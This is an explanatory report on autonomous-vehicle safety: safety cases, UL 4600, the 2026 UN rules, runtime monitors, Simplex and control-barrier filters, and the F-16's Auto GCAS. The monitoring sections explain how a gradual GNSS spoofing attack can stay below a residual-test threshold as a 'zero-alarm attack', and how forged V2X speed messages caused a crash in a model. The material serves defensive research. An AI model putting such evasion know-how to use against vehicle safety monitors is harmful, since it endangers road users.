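Unlike a set of test drives, the proof covers every speed, but it holds only while its assumptions are true. On the packed snow described earlier, the same car would need about 65 metres to stop. The proof also assumes that the software has detected the obstacle and measured its distance correctly, which is much harder to prove for learned perception. Checks during operation can detect when such an assumption no longer holds.

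### Why the main driving software still has to be sound

Runtime checks cannot make up for a poor primary controller, which does the normal driving. If the controller issued a dangerous command every 10,000 miles and a check stopped 99% of them, one would still get through every million miles. In Waymo's comparison, human-driven vehicles are in a crash that seriously injures or kills someone about once every 4.8 million miles. Many dangerous commands would not lead to a crash, but whether one did would depend largely on luck.

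The interventions carry risks too, because a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. In a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, the check would intervene 400 times a week. A check that uses the same perception as the primary controller may also miss a pedestrian that the controller misses, so the 99% figure would not apply in such cases. A better primary controller reduces both the interventions and the dangerous commands that get past the check.

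### Safety cases and UL 4600

Developers need a way to combine these kinds of evidence. One way is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Waymo uses a safety case when deciding whether to release a new version, and later checks that process against its crash record.

A small part of a safety case might look like this:

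- **Claim:** The car stays safe if a knock turns its lidar.
- **Argument:** The software compares lidar and camera positions every second, and slows the car if they disagree.
- **Evidence:** In fault-injection tests, it detected every rotation of half a degree or more.

A reviewer can look for gaps in a written safety argument. For example, the argument may assume that if the camera or lidar is knocked out of alignment, the two will disagree. But if they share a bracket, one knock could turn both by the same amount, and they would still agree. A count of test miles would not reveal this assumption.

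*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for vehicles at levels 3 to 5, and that UL 4600 and ISO 5083 help close the gap. UL 4600, first published in April 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address, but does not prescribe technology or a test the vehicle must pass. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

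The third edition of UL 4600 added driverless lorries in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, lists no newer edition. The standard describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to consider additional hazards specific to their vehicle.

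### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout a vehicle's life, and must show that their virtual tests are credible. After release, they must monitor and report on how the vehicles perform (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Each vehicle must also record safety data.

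The central requirement is a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft set no numerical performance thresholds. Regulators can therefore apply the rules to very different designs, but they have to judge how much evidence is enough.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the two versions the forum approved, which have different legal effects. UN Regulation 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that countries including the United States, China and Canada can adapt into national law.

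Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, provided no more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

China has moved faster with a national rule. Its delegate told UN experts in January that the rule was based on the draft template but had more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published the mandatory standard on 30 July and will apply it to new vehicle types from July 2027. The United States is updating its voluntary guidance and, according to Sidley, will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

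The quality of a safety case depends heavily on who reviews it. Because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, Consumer Reports (2026) warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment. It also asked for crash reports to include the miles driven, and for an explanation of how to measure equivalence to a careful human driver. These requests are reasonable because a company that judges its own safety case has little incentive to look for missing assumptions.

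GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Japan raised concerns about systems in which one AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. It is hard to see why such a model makes a particular choice, and investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause.

The Commission also wants manufacturers to track warning signs, such as near misses, because they occur more often than crashes. It presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes that tested how well simple measurements distinguish crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the estimated time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such measurements could reveal a software version that drives less safely before it injures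 anyone, although they may miss failures that begin without a close approach.

### CyRes and continuing evidence of resilience

UN Regulation 155 already requires vehicle makers to watch for attacks after sale. CyRes, the method proposed by Maple and colleagues, would also measure how well makers respond, and would produce evidence that a court or regulator could test. Its three principles are to detect, understand and act on attacks more reliably; to build deliberate differences into vehicles so that one attack does not work on all of them; and to update software continuously, before attacks happen.

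During an incident, the method tracks the fleet's average performance, P(t), on a scale from 0 (nothing works) to 1 (full function). The maker has to detect the attack, understand it and respond before it becomes a catastrophe. If detection takes 10 minutes, analysis two hours and the response one hour, the maker needs 190 minutes, which is too long if the attack can disable the fleet in 30. On-board diagnostics and simulation would help staff choose a response, and a permanent log would record each decision with its evidence.

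Maple and colleagues define resilience as the integral of performance, P(t), over the incident. Taken literally, this can give a slower recovery a higher score. If performance is 0.5 for 4 hours and then 0.9 for 10, the integral is 11 hours. If the first stage lasts 8 hours instead, the integral rises to 13, although the incident is worse. Adding up lost performance avoids this problem, giving losses of 3 and 5 hours. An average across cars can also hide danger, because 0.99 could mean that every car is slightly slow or that one in a hundred has no brakes.

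CyRes is a proposal without test results, and two of its principles make the mileage problem harder. If a maker divides its fleet evenly among four software variants, an attack that works on only one can reach a quarter of the cars. But each variant then gathers road experience at a quarter of the rate, and every update makes earlier miles less relevant. Makers can limit this problem by varying only the parts exposed to attackers, but a defect in the shared driving software could still affect every car.

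## Monitors that detect trouble while driving

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the vehicle and its surroundings still meet stated conditions. The monitor only raises an alarm, and other software then has to slow the car or switch to a backup controller. Four common kinds of monitor detect different problems:

| Monitor | Input | Test | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
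| Component health and timing | Status messages, timestamps, image quality | Data arrives on time and in usable form | The name of a late, silent or degraded component | Wrong data that arrives on time |
| Agreement with a physical model | A measurement and a prediction | The difference is within its normal range | An alarm about a sensor | Slow drift, or an error in both values |
| Formal rule | Distances and speeds over time | The recorded values satisfy the rule | A pass or fail, with a margin | Objects that perception missed |
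| Unfamiliar input | Images or a network's internal values | The input resembles the training data | A novelty score | Familiar scenes that the network misjudges |

### Component health and timing

The simplest monitors check that each component is running. A program sends a "heartbeat" message at regular intervals, and a timer raises an alarm if the next one doesn't arrive on time. A camera that takes 30 images a second should deliver one every 33 milliseconds, so a monitor with a limit of 100 milliseconds raises an alarm after about three missing images. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 1.5 metres in that time.

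Other monitors check whether the data is usable. *ReSonAte*, by Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, equips a simulated car with detectors for blurred and blocked cameras. The blur detector measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, and flags an image if this sharpness varies too little across it. The blockage detector flags an image if connected black pixels cover more than 15% of it.

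Neither kind of check can detect wrong data that looks normal and arrives on time. The lidar with the bent bracket would pass both. A camera that kept sending the same sharp image with new timestamps would also pass, unless the monitor compared successive images.

### Agreement with a physical model

A residual test compares a measurement y with a predicted value ŷ and scales the difference by its expected spread:

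r = y − ŷ

z = r² / σ²

Here r is the residual and σ is its standard deviation when nothing is wrong. The monitor raises an alarm if z exceeds a threshold T. To test several measurements together, engineers replace σ² with a matrix Σ of expected variances and correlations, and calculate z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r.

Suppose a car is driving straight ahead and checks its satellite position ten times a second. Its wheel and motion sensors predict no sideways movement since the last check, but the satellite positions show 6 centimetres. If σ is 3 centimetres, z is 4. Engineers can set T by choosing a tolerable false-alarm probability, as *Risk Assessment for Nonlinear Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealth Attacks* (2024) does. If errors follow a bell curve, a probability of one in a million gives a T of about 23.9, and z reaches T when the difference is 14.7 centimetres. The 6-centimetre difference therefore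 raises no alarm, but a forged jump of several metres would raise one at once.

A slow forgery can stay below the threshold at every check. The false drift of 0.1 metres per second described earlier adds only 1 centimetre between checks. An attacker who knew the threshold and could predict the residual could add 14 centimetres each time and shift the position by a lane's width in 2.5 seconds instead of 35. *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019) calls this kind of deception a zero-alarm attack.

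Forged measurements can also shift the prediction they are checked against. Many vehicles blend each new measurement into their position estimate, then use that estimate to predict the next measurement. If the software moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new reading, the 1-centimetre steps produce a residual that settles at 5 centimetres, however far the forged position moves.

Adding up the residuals can expose a slow drift if the predictions come only from the car's own motion sensors. After n checks, the drift adds up to n centimetres, while independent random errors add up to only about 3√n centimetres. The total passes the one-in-a-million limit after about 22 seconds, when the position is 2.2 metres wrong. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes an earlier monitor that adds up small discrepancies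 and detects slow, centimetre-level deviations in under 60 seconds. However, adding up residuals also magnifies small faults in the car's own sensors. At 15 metres per second, a heading error of 0.4 degrees produces the same sideways drift as the forgery.

Most research on forged satellite signals has concentrated on sudden attacks, according to *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025). *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) addresses gradual ones. Its method calculates the scaled residual, the residual's change since the last step, and the change in that change. A separate small neural network processes each series, and the method combines the results into a probability of attack.

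On two of the three sets of real driving data used for testing, the method had the best F1 scores of those compared, 0.95 and 0.98. The F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases detected), and a perfect score is 1. In one set the method detected both attacks within four measurements, but two attacks are a small sample. The method also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the onboard motion sensors.

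### Driving rules with a margin

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about measurements that change over time. G[a,b] means "always, from a to b seconds from now", and F[a,b] means "at some point in that period". *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a tool that turns such rules into monitors. Each monitor calculates a margin, called robustness, which is positive if the rule holds and negative if it fails.

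Suppose a car at 15 metres per second has to keep a time gap of 1.4 seconds, which is 21 metres. For a period of four seconds, the rule is:

G[0,4](d ≥ 21)

Another car then cuts in, and the monitor records these distances:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (metres) | 25 | 22 | 19 | 20 | 23 |
| Margin, d − 21 | +4 | +1 | −2 | −1 | +2 |

"Always" takes the smallest margin, so the result is −2: the car broke the rule by 2 metres. That is a harsh verdict on a car that did not cause the cut-in. A more tolerant rule gives it two seconds to restore the distance:

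G[0,2] F[0,2](d ≥ 21)

"At some point" takes the largest margin in each two-second period. For the periods starting at 0, 1 and 2 seconds, the largest margins are +4, +1 and +2. "Always" then takes the smallest of these, so the overall margin is +1 and the car passes the check.

A monitor has to wait before it can judge a rule about the future. Yamaguchi and colleagues postpone the verdict until the period covered by the rule ends, so the full verdict on the tolerant rule arrives after four seconds. A monitor can immediately judge a rule about the past, such as "the distance has been at least 21 metres for the last four seconds". The margin can also provide early warning. One second before the car broke the strict rule, the margin had fallen from +4 to +1.

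A car can also satisfy a rule simply because the rule's condition was never met. For example, the rule "If the software detects a pedestrian, the car slows within one second" holds whenever the software misses the pedestrian. RTAMT supports an extension that separates a system's inputs from its outputs and identifies such cases, but it cannot reveal that a pedestrian was there.

### Monitors derived from security threats

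Engineers can choose what to monitor by starting from possible attacks. Farrell, Bradbury and colleagues did this for vehicles' regular V2X broadcasts in *Security-Minded Verification of Cooperative Awareness Messages*. They listed the threats, rated their risks and concentrated on forged messages and denial of service, which stops vehicles from sending or processing messages in time.

They studied forgery by modelling three cars in a line and using a program that explores every possible run of the model. Their safety rule required each car to stay behind the one in front. The rule held until they added an attacker, who told the middle car that the leader was travelling at speed 1 when its speed was 5. The middle car slowed down and the last car ran into it.

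The researchers also converted this rule into a runtime monitor but did not test it in operation. As written, the monitor would raise an alarm only when one car had already reached another. To be useful on the road, it would need a safety distance and a margin like the one above.

A monitor for denial of service was tested in a traffic simulation. A receiving car has to check the signature on each message, which takes 14 milliseconds with one signature scheme and 8 milliseconds with a less secure one. It can therefore process 71 or 125 messages a second, and the monitor raises an alarm if more than that number are waiting in the queue. Each simulated car sent ten messages a second.

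| Signature check | Queue limit | Over the limit, 2 cars | Over the limit, up to 50 cars | Cars on the road at the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 ms | 71 | 0% | 94.7% of observations | 10 |
| 8 ms | 125 | 0% | 67.3% of observations | 16 |

Ordinary traffic can cause this overload, since eight neighbours send 80 messages a second. The monitor correctly detects that the car cannot keep up, but queue length alone does not distinguish an attack from a busy road. Each alarm records which car sent the latest message, which may help investigators find the cause. Misbehaviour detection, which checks the contents of messages, could provide further evidence.

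### Unfamiliar inputs and learned planners

Learned perception models are less reliable on scenes unlike their training data, so some monitors measure how unusual an input is. One method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. After training on ordinary scenes, it reconstructs similar ones well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar scene. The autoencoder in *ReSonAte* detected unusually bright scenes with an F1 score of 0.98.

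Unusual scenes do not always lead to driving mistakes, which also happen in ordinary scenes. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested several monitors on a learned planner called VAD. A plan counted as a failure if it differed from the human driver's path by more than 2 metres on average over three seconds, or caused a collision that the human's path avoided. About 31% of 5,119 plans failed.

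Each score below is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Basis of the warning | Score |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar camera features | 0.500 |
| Unfamiliar features in the planner's overhead view | 0.526 |
| Planner's internal values, after training on failures | 0.844 |
| Car's motion, route command and planned path, after training on failures | 0.900 |
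| Both sets of information, after training on failures | 0.890 |

Novelty barely predicted these failures. It worked better for a second network, which draws lane maps, scoring up to 0.729. For both networks, a monitor that used only information available outside the network did better than one that used its internal values. Manufacturers may therefore be able to monitor some learned planners without access to their internals.

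The scores are high partly because the researchers defined failure by how far the planned path was from a human's path, which the plan itself helps to predict. When they instead defined failure as passing within 1 metre of another road user, the scores with internal and with external information were both about 0.70. The tests used recorded drives, so they do not show whether acting on the warnings would prevent crashes.

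Some newer planners also produce a written reason for each manoeuvre, so a monitor can check whether the planned path matches the text. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examines 150 plans from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. The monitor should raise an alarm if, for example, the text reads "nudge left" but the path goes straight on. A language model compared the two using the path's position relative to the mapped lane, because without the lane data, ordinary driving round a bend could look like a lane change.

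People first judged whether each written reason was accurate, safe and logical, and rejected a third of them. The remaining 100 plans included nine unsafe ones. With the best-performing language model, the monitor flagged seven of the nine and raised 18 false alarms on the 91 safe plans. Of two autoencoder monitors, one flagged three of the unsafe plans and the other flagged none.

Checking consistency was more useful than measuring novelty in this small test, but it is not ready to control a car. It depends on people to reject bad reasons, and most of its alarms were about safe plans. One of the language models was also too slow, taking 3.75 seconds to check each plan when the planner produces ten a second. A faster model took 0.1 seconds but raised 38 false alarms.

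### False alarms and repeated checks

Ten checks a second amount to 36,000 an hour. If each has a false-alarm probability of one in a million, the expected number of false alarms per vehicle-hour is:

36,000 × 0.000001 = 0.036

A monitor that raises one false alarm every 28 hours in a single car would raise 36 an hour across 1,000 vehicles. With 20 such monitors in each car, the fleet would have 720 false alarms an hour. Stopping in traffic for each one would create a new danger.

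Requiring several alarms in a row reduces the number of false alarms. If each check has a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100 and the errors are independent, three consecutive false alarms have a probability of 1 in a million. In the satellite example, engineers could then lower the limit from 14.7 to 7.7 centimetres and detect smaller errors.

The third alarm comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 15 metres per second travels 3 metres in that time. A check may also miss a real fault. If each check detects the fault 80% of the time, the chance that the first three all detect it is only 51%. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) describes the same trade-off between sensitivity and response time when a monitor combines several measurements.

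False alarms also tend to cluster, because a cause such as low sun can last for several seconds. If the first false alarm has a 1% chance of occurring and each one makes the next 50% likely, the probability of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 400. That is 2,500 times the probability for independent errors.

Yu and colleagues measured this trade-off with one of their language models. Requiring two consecutive alarms raised the share of alarms that correctly identified a mismatch between reason and path from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches detected from 88% to 60%.

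The right threshold also depends on what the alarm triggers. With a strict threshold, the lane-based monitor detected only 27% to 42% of mismatches, but 77% to 88% of its alarms were correct, depending on the language model. This setting suits a disruptive response such as an emergency stop. A looser threshold, which detects most mismatches but raises many false alarms, is better for selecting drives for engineers to review later.

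### ReSonAte's changing estimate of risk

A car can combine several monitors into one estimate instead of responding to each alarm separately. Hartsell and colleagues base their estimate on a bow-tie diagram, which shows how an ordinary event could lead to an accident and which safeguards could prevent it. In their simulation, the events were pedestrians crossing and vehicles in the car's path. The first safeguard was the camera-based network that drove the car, and the second was radar-based emergency braking.

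The estimated collision rate is the rate of such events multiplied by the probability that each safeguard fails. Suppose the car meets one obstacle a minute, the network fails to slow down for 30% of them, and emergency braking fails in 20% of those cases:

1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 collisions a minute

If a monitor reports a blurred camera and the network's failure probability rises to 60%, the estimate doubles to 0.12. If the radar then breaks down, emergency braking fails every time and the estimate rises to 0.6. The software can stop the car when the estimate passes a chosen limit.

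The researchers obtained the real probabilities from simulations with different weather and camera faults, then tested the estimates in 608 simulated drives. The changing estimate matched the results better than a single fixed collision rate, even though the fixed rate was calculated afterwards from the same drives. The log-likelihood was −709.8 for the changing estimate and −740.7 for the fixed rate (higher is better). The changing estimate tended to be too high when it exceeded one collision a minute.

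The simulated car averaged 0.83 collisions a minute, so the test is weak evidence that the method could estimate the much rarer crashes of a robotaxi. Calculating the risk took only 0.3 milliseconds, but adding the monitors raised the processing time from 24 to 217 milliseconds per cycle, which is too slow for a planner that has to produce ten plans a second.

### Why independence matters and what it costs

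Hartsell and colleagues assume that the safeguards share no cause of failure, so they multiply the failure probabilities. The same assumption matters when a monitor checks a planner. If the planner misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and an independent monitor misses 1 in 100, together they would miss 1 in a million. But if half of the planner's misses came from glare that also blinded the monitor, this common-cause failure would raise the figure to about 1 in 20,000.

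An error in a shared map can affect the planner and the monitor in the same way. If the map shows a lane that no longer exists, a monitor that measures the car's position in that lane will not flag the planner's mistake. The monitor tested by Yu and colleagues relies on a map and on reasons produced by the same model that produces the path. If that model wrongly detects an empty lane, its reason and path may agree. Two of the nine unsafe plans matched their reasons, so even a perfect consistency check would have missed them.

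Learned models can make the same mistakes even when they use different sensors. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of networks that predict the results of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that shared training data and internal representations can make a system and its evaluator fail together. For instance, two networks trained on the same recordings may both perform poorly on a kind of vehicle that those recordings rarely include.

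A separate source of information can prevent a shared mistake. Farrell and colleagues had the modelled cars check distances with lidar, stop if the car in front was too close, and speed up if it was too far away. The forged speed message then no longer caused a crash. An attacker would also have to deceive the lidar to defeat this check.

A fully separate monitor needs its own sensor, computer and power supply, and it may provide less information. If it uses radar to avoid depending on the cameras, for example, it cannot read a traffic light. Heavy rain also made the radar data noisier in the *ReSonAte* simulations.

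Separate systems will also disagree more often. If a camera detects a pedestrian and a radar does not, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. A third sensor could help identify the error, but it would add cost and data to process. Without one, the car can slow down whenever either sensor detects a pedestrian, but it will sometimes brake when no one is there.

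## Overriding an unsafe command

Runtime assurance goes further than a monitor's alarm: it checks each command from the driving software and changes or replaces the unsafe ones before they reach the steering and brakes. Each cycle has three steps:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. A check predicts where that command would take the vehicle.
3. If the predicted state is safe, the command passes unchanged. If not, the check alters the command or replaces it with one from a backup controller, which is simpler and better verified.

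*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), explains that the check needs only the vehicle's state and the proposed command. The primary controller can therefore be a neural network or a person, and engineers can change it without verifying the check again. That suits a robotaxi fleet, whose driving software changes often.

Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described this arrangement in 1998 as the Simplex architecture, a way to safely upgrade control software in a running system. It pairs a high-performance controller with a verified one that takes over when safety is at risk. A Simplex system always uses one controller or the other, while some later methods adjust the proposed command.

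### The safe set

A car that has not hit anything may already be certain to crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet (0.6 metres) from a wall and heading towards it at 100 mph. The car still satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but no command can prevent the crash.

They call the states that do not yet break a limit the constraint set. The safe set is smaller. It contains only the states from which an available controller can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the two conditions are:

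Constraint set: d ≥ 0

Safe set: h = d − vτ − v² / 2a ≥ 0

The safe set uses the stopping rule described earlier, where d is distance, v is speed, a is braking deceleration and τ is the delay before the brakes act. The rule gives h, the distance that would be left after the car stopped.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) holds that speed for 0.4 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It travels 8 metres before braking and 33.3 metres while braking, so it needs 41.3 metres to stop. A gap of 45 metres leaves 3.7 metres to spare, but with a gap of 40 metres the car is outside the safe set, even though it is still in the constraint set.

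The safe set depends on what the backup controller can do. A car that can also change lanes may be safe at 40 metres if the next lane is free.

### Testing the next state

In the explicit version of the Simplex test, engineers work out the formula for h in advance, and the software evaluates it at every step. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, describe a filter of this kind:

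u = u₀ if h(x′) ≥ 0

u = u₁ otherwise

The primary controller computes a candidate command u₀, the backup controller computes another, u₁, and u is the command that reaches the actuators. The predicted state x′ is the one the vehicle would reach after following u₀ for one time step.

Suppose the check runs ten times a second and the primary controller commands a steady 20 metres per second. At a gap of 45 metres, the next gap would be 43 metres, so the command passes. At 43 metres, the next gap would be 41 metres, which is too short, so the backup starts braking and the car stops with 1.7 metres to spare. If the check used only the current gap, braking would not start until 41 metres, too late for the car to stop in time.

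For a more complicated vehicle, engineers may be unable to find a formula for the whole safe set. The implicit test instead simulates the backup controller from x′ for a period T. The proposed command passes only if the simulated vehicle meets two conditions:

- It stays within every limit for the whole period.
- It ends in a backup set, a small group of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still in a suitable place.

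Without the second condition, the test could approve a simulation that ended just before a crash.

Each test has drawbacks. An explicit formula is quick to evaluate, but the methods for finding one often produce a set much smaller than the true safe set, so the check intervenes too early. A simulation can account for a new obstacle as soon as the software detects it, but the longer the simulation, the more it magnifies small errors in the starting measurements. It also tests only separate moments, so it could miss a brief violation between them unless engineers add a margin.

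A Simplex system also needs a rule for handing control back. If it does so as soon as the proposed command passes the test, it may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which can wear out the actuators and jolt passengers. A latched system avoids this by keeping the backup in control until the vehicle meets a separate condition, such as coming to a stop.

### Altering a command

Control barrier functions allow a filter to make smaller corrections. The method limits how fast the safety margin h may shrink:

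dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. A vehicle is therefore allowed to reduce its margin quickly when the margin is large, but not at all when it is at the edge of the safe set.

The command affects dh/dt through the vehicle's motion:

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u)

In this equation, x is the vehicle's state, f(x) is how the state would change without a command, and g(x) is the effect of the command u. The gradient ∇h(x) describes how the margin changes with a small change in each part of the state. The filter chooses the command that minimizes ‖u − u₀‖², the squared difference from the proposed command u₀, among those that satisfy the limit and that the actuators can carry out.

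In the braking example, let u be the car's acceleration, with negative values for braking, and let α(h) = γh, where γ is 1 per second. To allow for the delay, the filter calculates h from the gap that will remain when the command takes effect. The limit then becomes:

u ≤ a(γh / v − 1)

The table shows the result at each distance for a car travelling at 20 metres per second whose primary controller proposes to hold that speed.

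| Gap now | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 28.7 m | +2.6 m/s² | Hold speed, as proposed |
| 60 m | 18.7 m | −0.4 m/s² | Brake at 0.4 m/s² |
| 50 m | 8.7 m | −3.4 m/s² | Brake at 3.4 m/s² |
| 41.3 m | 0 m | −6.0 m/s² | Brake at 6.0 m/s² |

The Simplex filter would do nothing until 43 metres and then brake at the full 6 metres per second squared. The barrier method starts braking earlier and more gently. Engineers can adjust this with γ. If they double it, the car brakes at only 0.8 metres per second squared at 50 metres and has to brake harder later.

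The method still needs a valid h, which is hard to find for a vehicle with complicated dynamics. If h does not account for what the actuators can do, the vehicle may reach a state in which no available command satisfies the limit.

### The same gap on a wet road

If rain halves the car's maximum deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 74.7 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A check that assumes a dry road would still approve a gap of 45 metres. Even braking as hard as it could, the car would then hit a stationary obstacle at about 13 metres per second (30 mph).

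The check works as built, but its value of a is wrong, a model mismatch that testing on dry roads would not reveal.

Engineers could assume a wet road at all times, but the car would keep an extra 33 metres of distance in dry weather. A better check would adjust the assumed braking deceleration, a, to the road conditions and use a cautious value when the conditions are uncertain. At a = 3 m/s², the highest speed at which the car could stop within 45 metres is about 15 metres per second (34 mph).

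### Auto GCAS in the F-16

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance in F-16 fighters since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5g. Hobbs and colleagues classify Auto GCAS as an implicit Simplex system, with the pilot as the primary controller.

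In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. His aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under 10 seconds while his instructor called on him to recover. Auto GCAS took control around the instructor's third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system is designed to stop pilots from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, which accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and says the system can prevent 98% of such deaths. These counts do not show how often the system failed to prevent a crash.

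Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. By the 3/r rule from road testing, this gives 95% confidence that the system would fail less than once in about 560 recoveries under similar conditions.

More air forces are adopting the ground collision avoidance system. The US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, as NEWSru.co.il reported in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

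The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to decide that the system should take over only when less than 1.5 seconds remain in which a recovery could still succeed.

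This success does not transfer directly to traffic. The ground stays where the map shows it, but other road users move and react to the car. An aircraft that pulls up usually flies into empty air, whereas a car that brakes hard may have another vehicle close behind it. Cars also drive close to obstacles all the time. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, and a city street nearly always has something to hit within that distance.

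Auto GCAS also does not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because the pilot can still fly the aircraft. A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so its safety check cannot simply switch off when a subsystem fails.

### Choosing among several backups

A car with only one backup manoeuvre has no safe fallback if conditions make that manoeuvre unsafe. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the filter several to choose from. At every step, the filter simulates each manoeuvre and discards those that break a limit or leave no permitted command. From the rest, it selects the one that leaves the widest range of permitted commands, then changes the proposed command as little as possible to bring it within that range.

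The researchers tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway with a patch of black ice, where the friction coefficient fell from 1.0 to 0.25. Each of the 100 runs had one or two obstacles on the ice. The primary controller had a target speed of 10 metres per second (22 mph) and was designed to ignore the obstacles, so only the filter could avoid them. The library contained braking, a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right and the primary controller's own plan.

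| Method | Manoeuvres available | Failed runs | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier filters | Braking only | 62% to 78% | 0.2 to 23 ms |
| The same four filters | One fixed lane change | 14% to 82% | 0.2 to 23 ms |
| Earlier filter with several backups | All four | 0% | 494 ms |
| Policy library, choosing the smallest change | All four | 34% | 19 ms |
| Policy library, choosing the widest range | All four | 0% | 6 ms |

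Having several manoeuvres to choose from made the biggest difference, since the earlier filter with several backups also had no failures. The new method's advantage over that filter was that it ran about 83 times faster. Its checks took 6 milliseconds on average, compared with 494 for the earlier filter, which made it fast enough for a controller that issues a command every 10 milliseconds. The rule for choosing a manoeuvre also mattered, because picking the smallest immediate change can leave the car with few options when conditions worsen.

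The filter had no failures in 100 runs, but the true failure rate in this scenario could be as high as about 3%. The filter also received the correct friction value as soon as the car reached the ice, whereas a real car might need time to estimate it. The researchers ran physical tests on a small indoor rover and a quadrotor, but not on a car.

The mathematical guarantee is also limited. In the highway test, the filter simulated only the next three seconds. A manoeuvre that was safe for that long might still leave the car with no safe way to continue. Kim and colleagues prove lasting safety only for a library of verified backups, with fixed road conditions and limits. They also assume that the car's map of free space is correct.

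### Commands that avoid collisions but are still wrong

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, mostly without hitting anything. A check only for collisions could have approved every command. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds conditions about the trip: the car must pass its required checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and have enough fuel to finish. The framework predicts several steps ahead and rejects any command that would break a driving limit or one of these conditions.

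Researchers tested a new runtime assurance check in a simplified highway simulator by giving the car faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint. Each method had 108 runs. Without runtime assurance, the car completed 44% of its trips. With a Simplex check for driving safety, it also completed 44%, and the check detected none of the trip faults. The new check raised the completion rate to 73% and detected faults in 59% of runs. It also cut the share of runs in which the car entered a restricted area from 31% to 15%.

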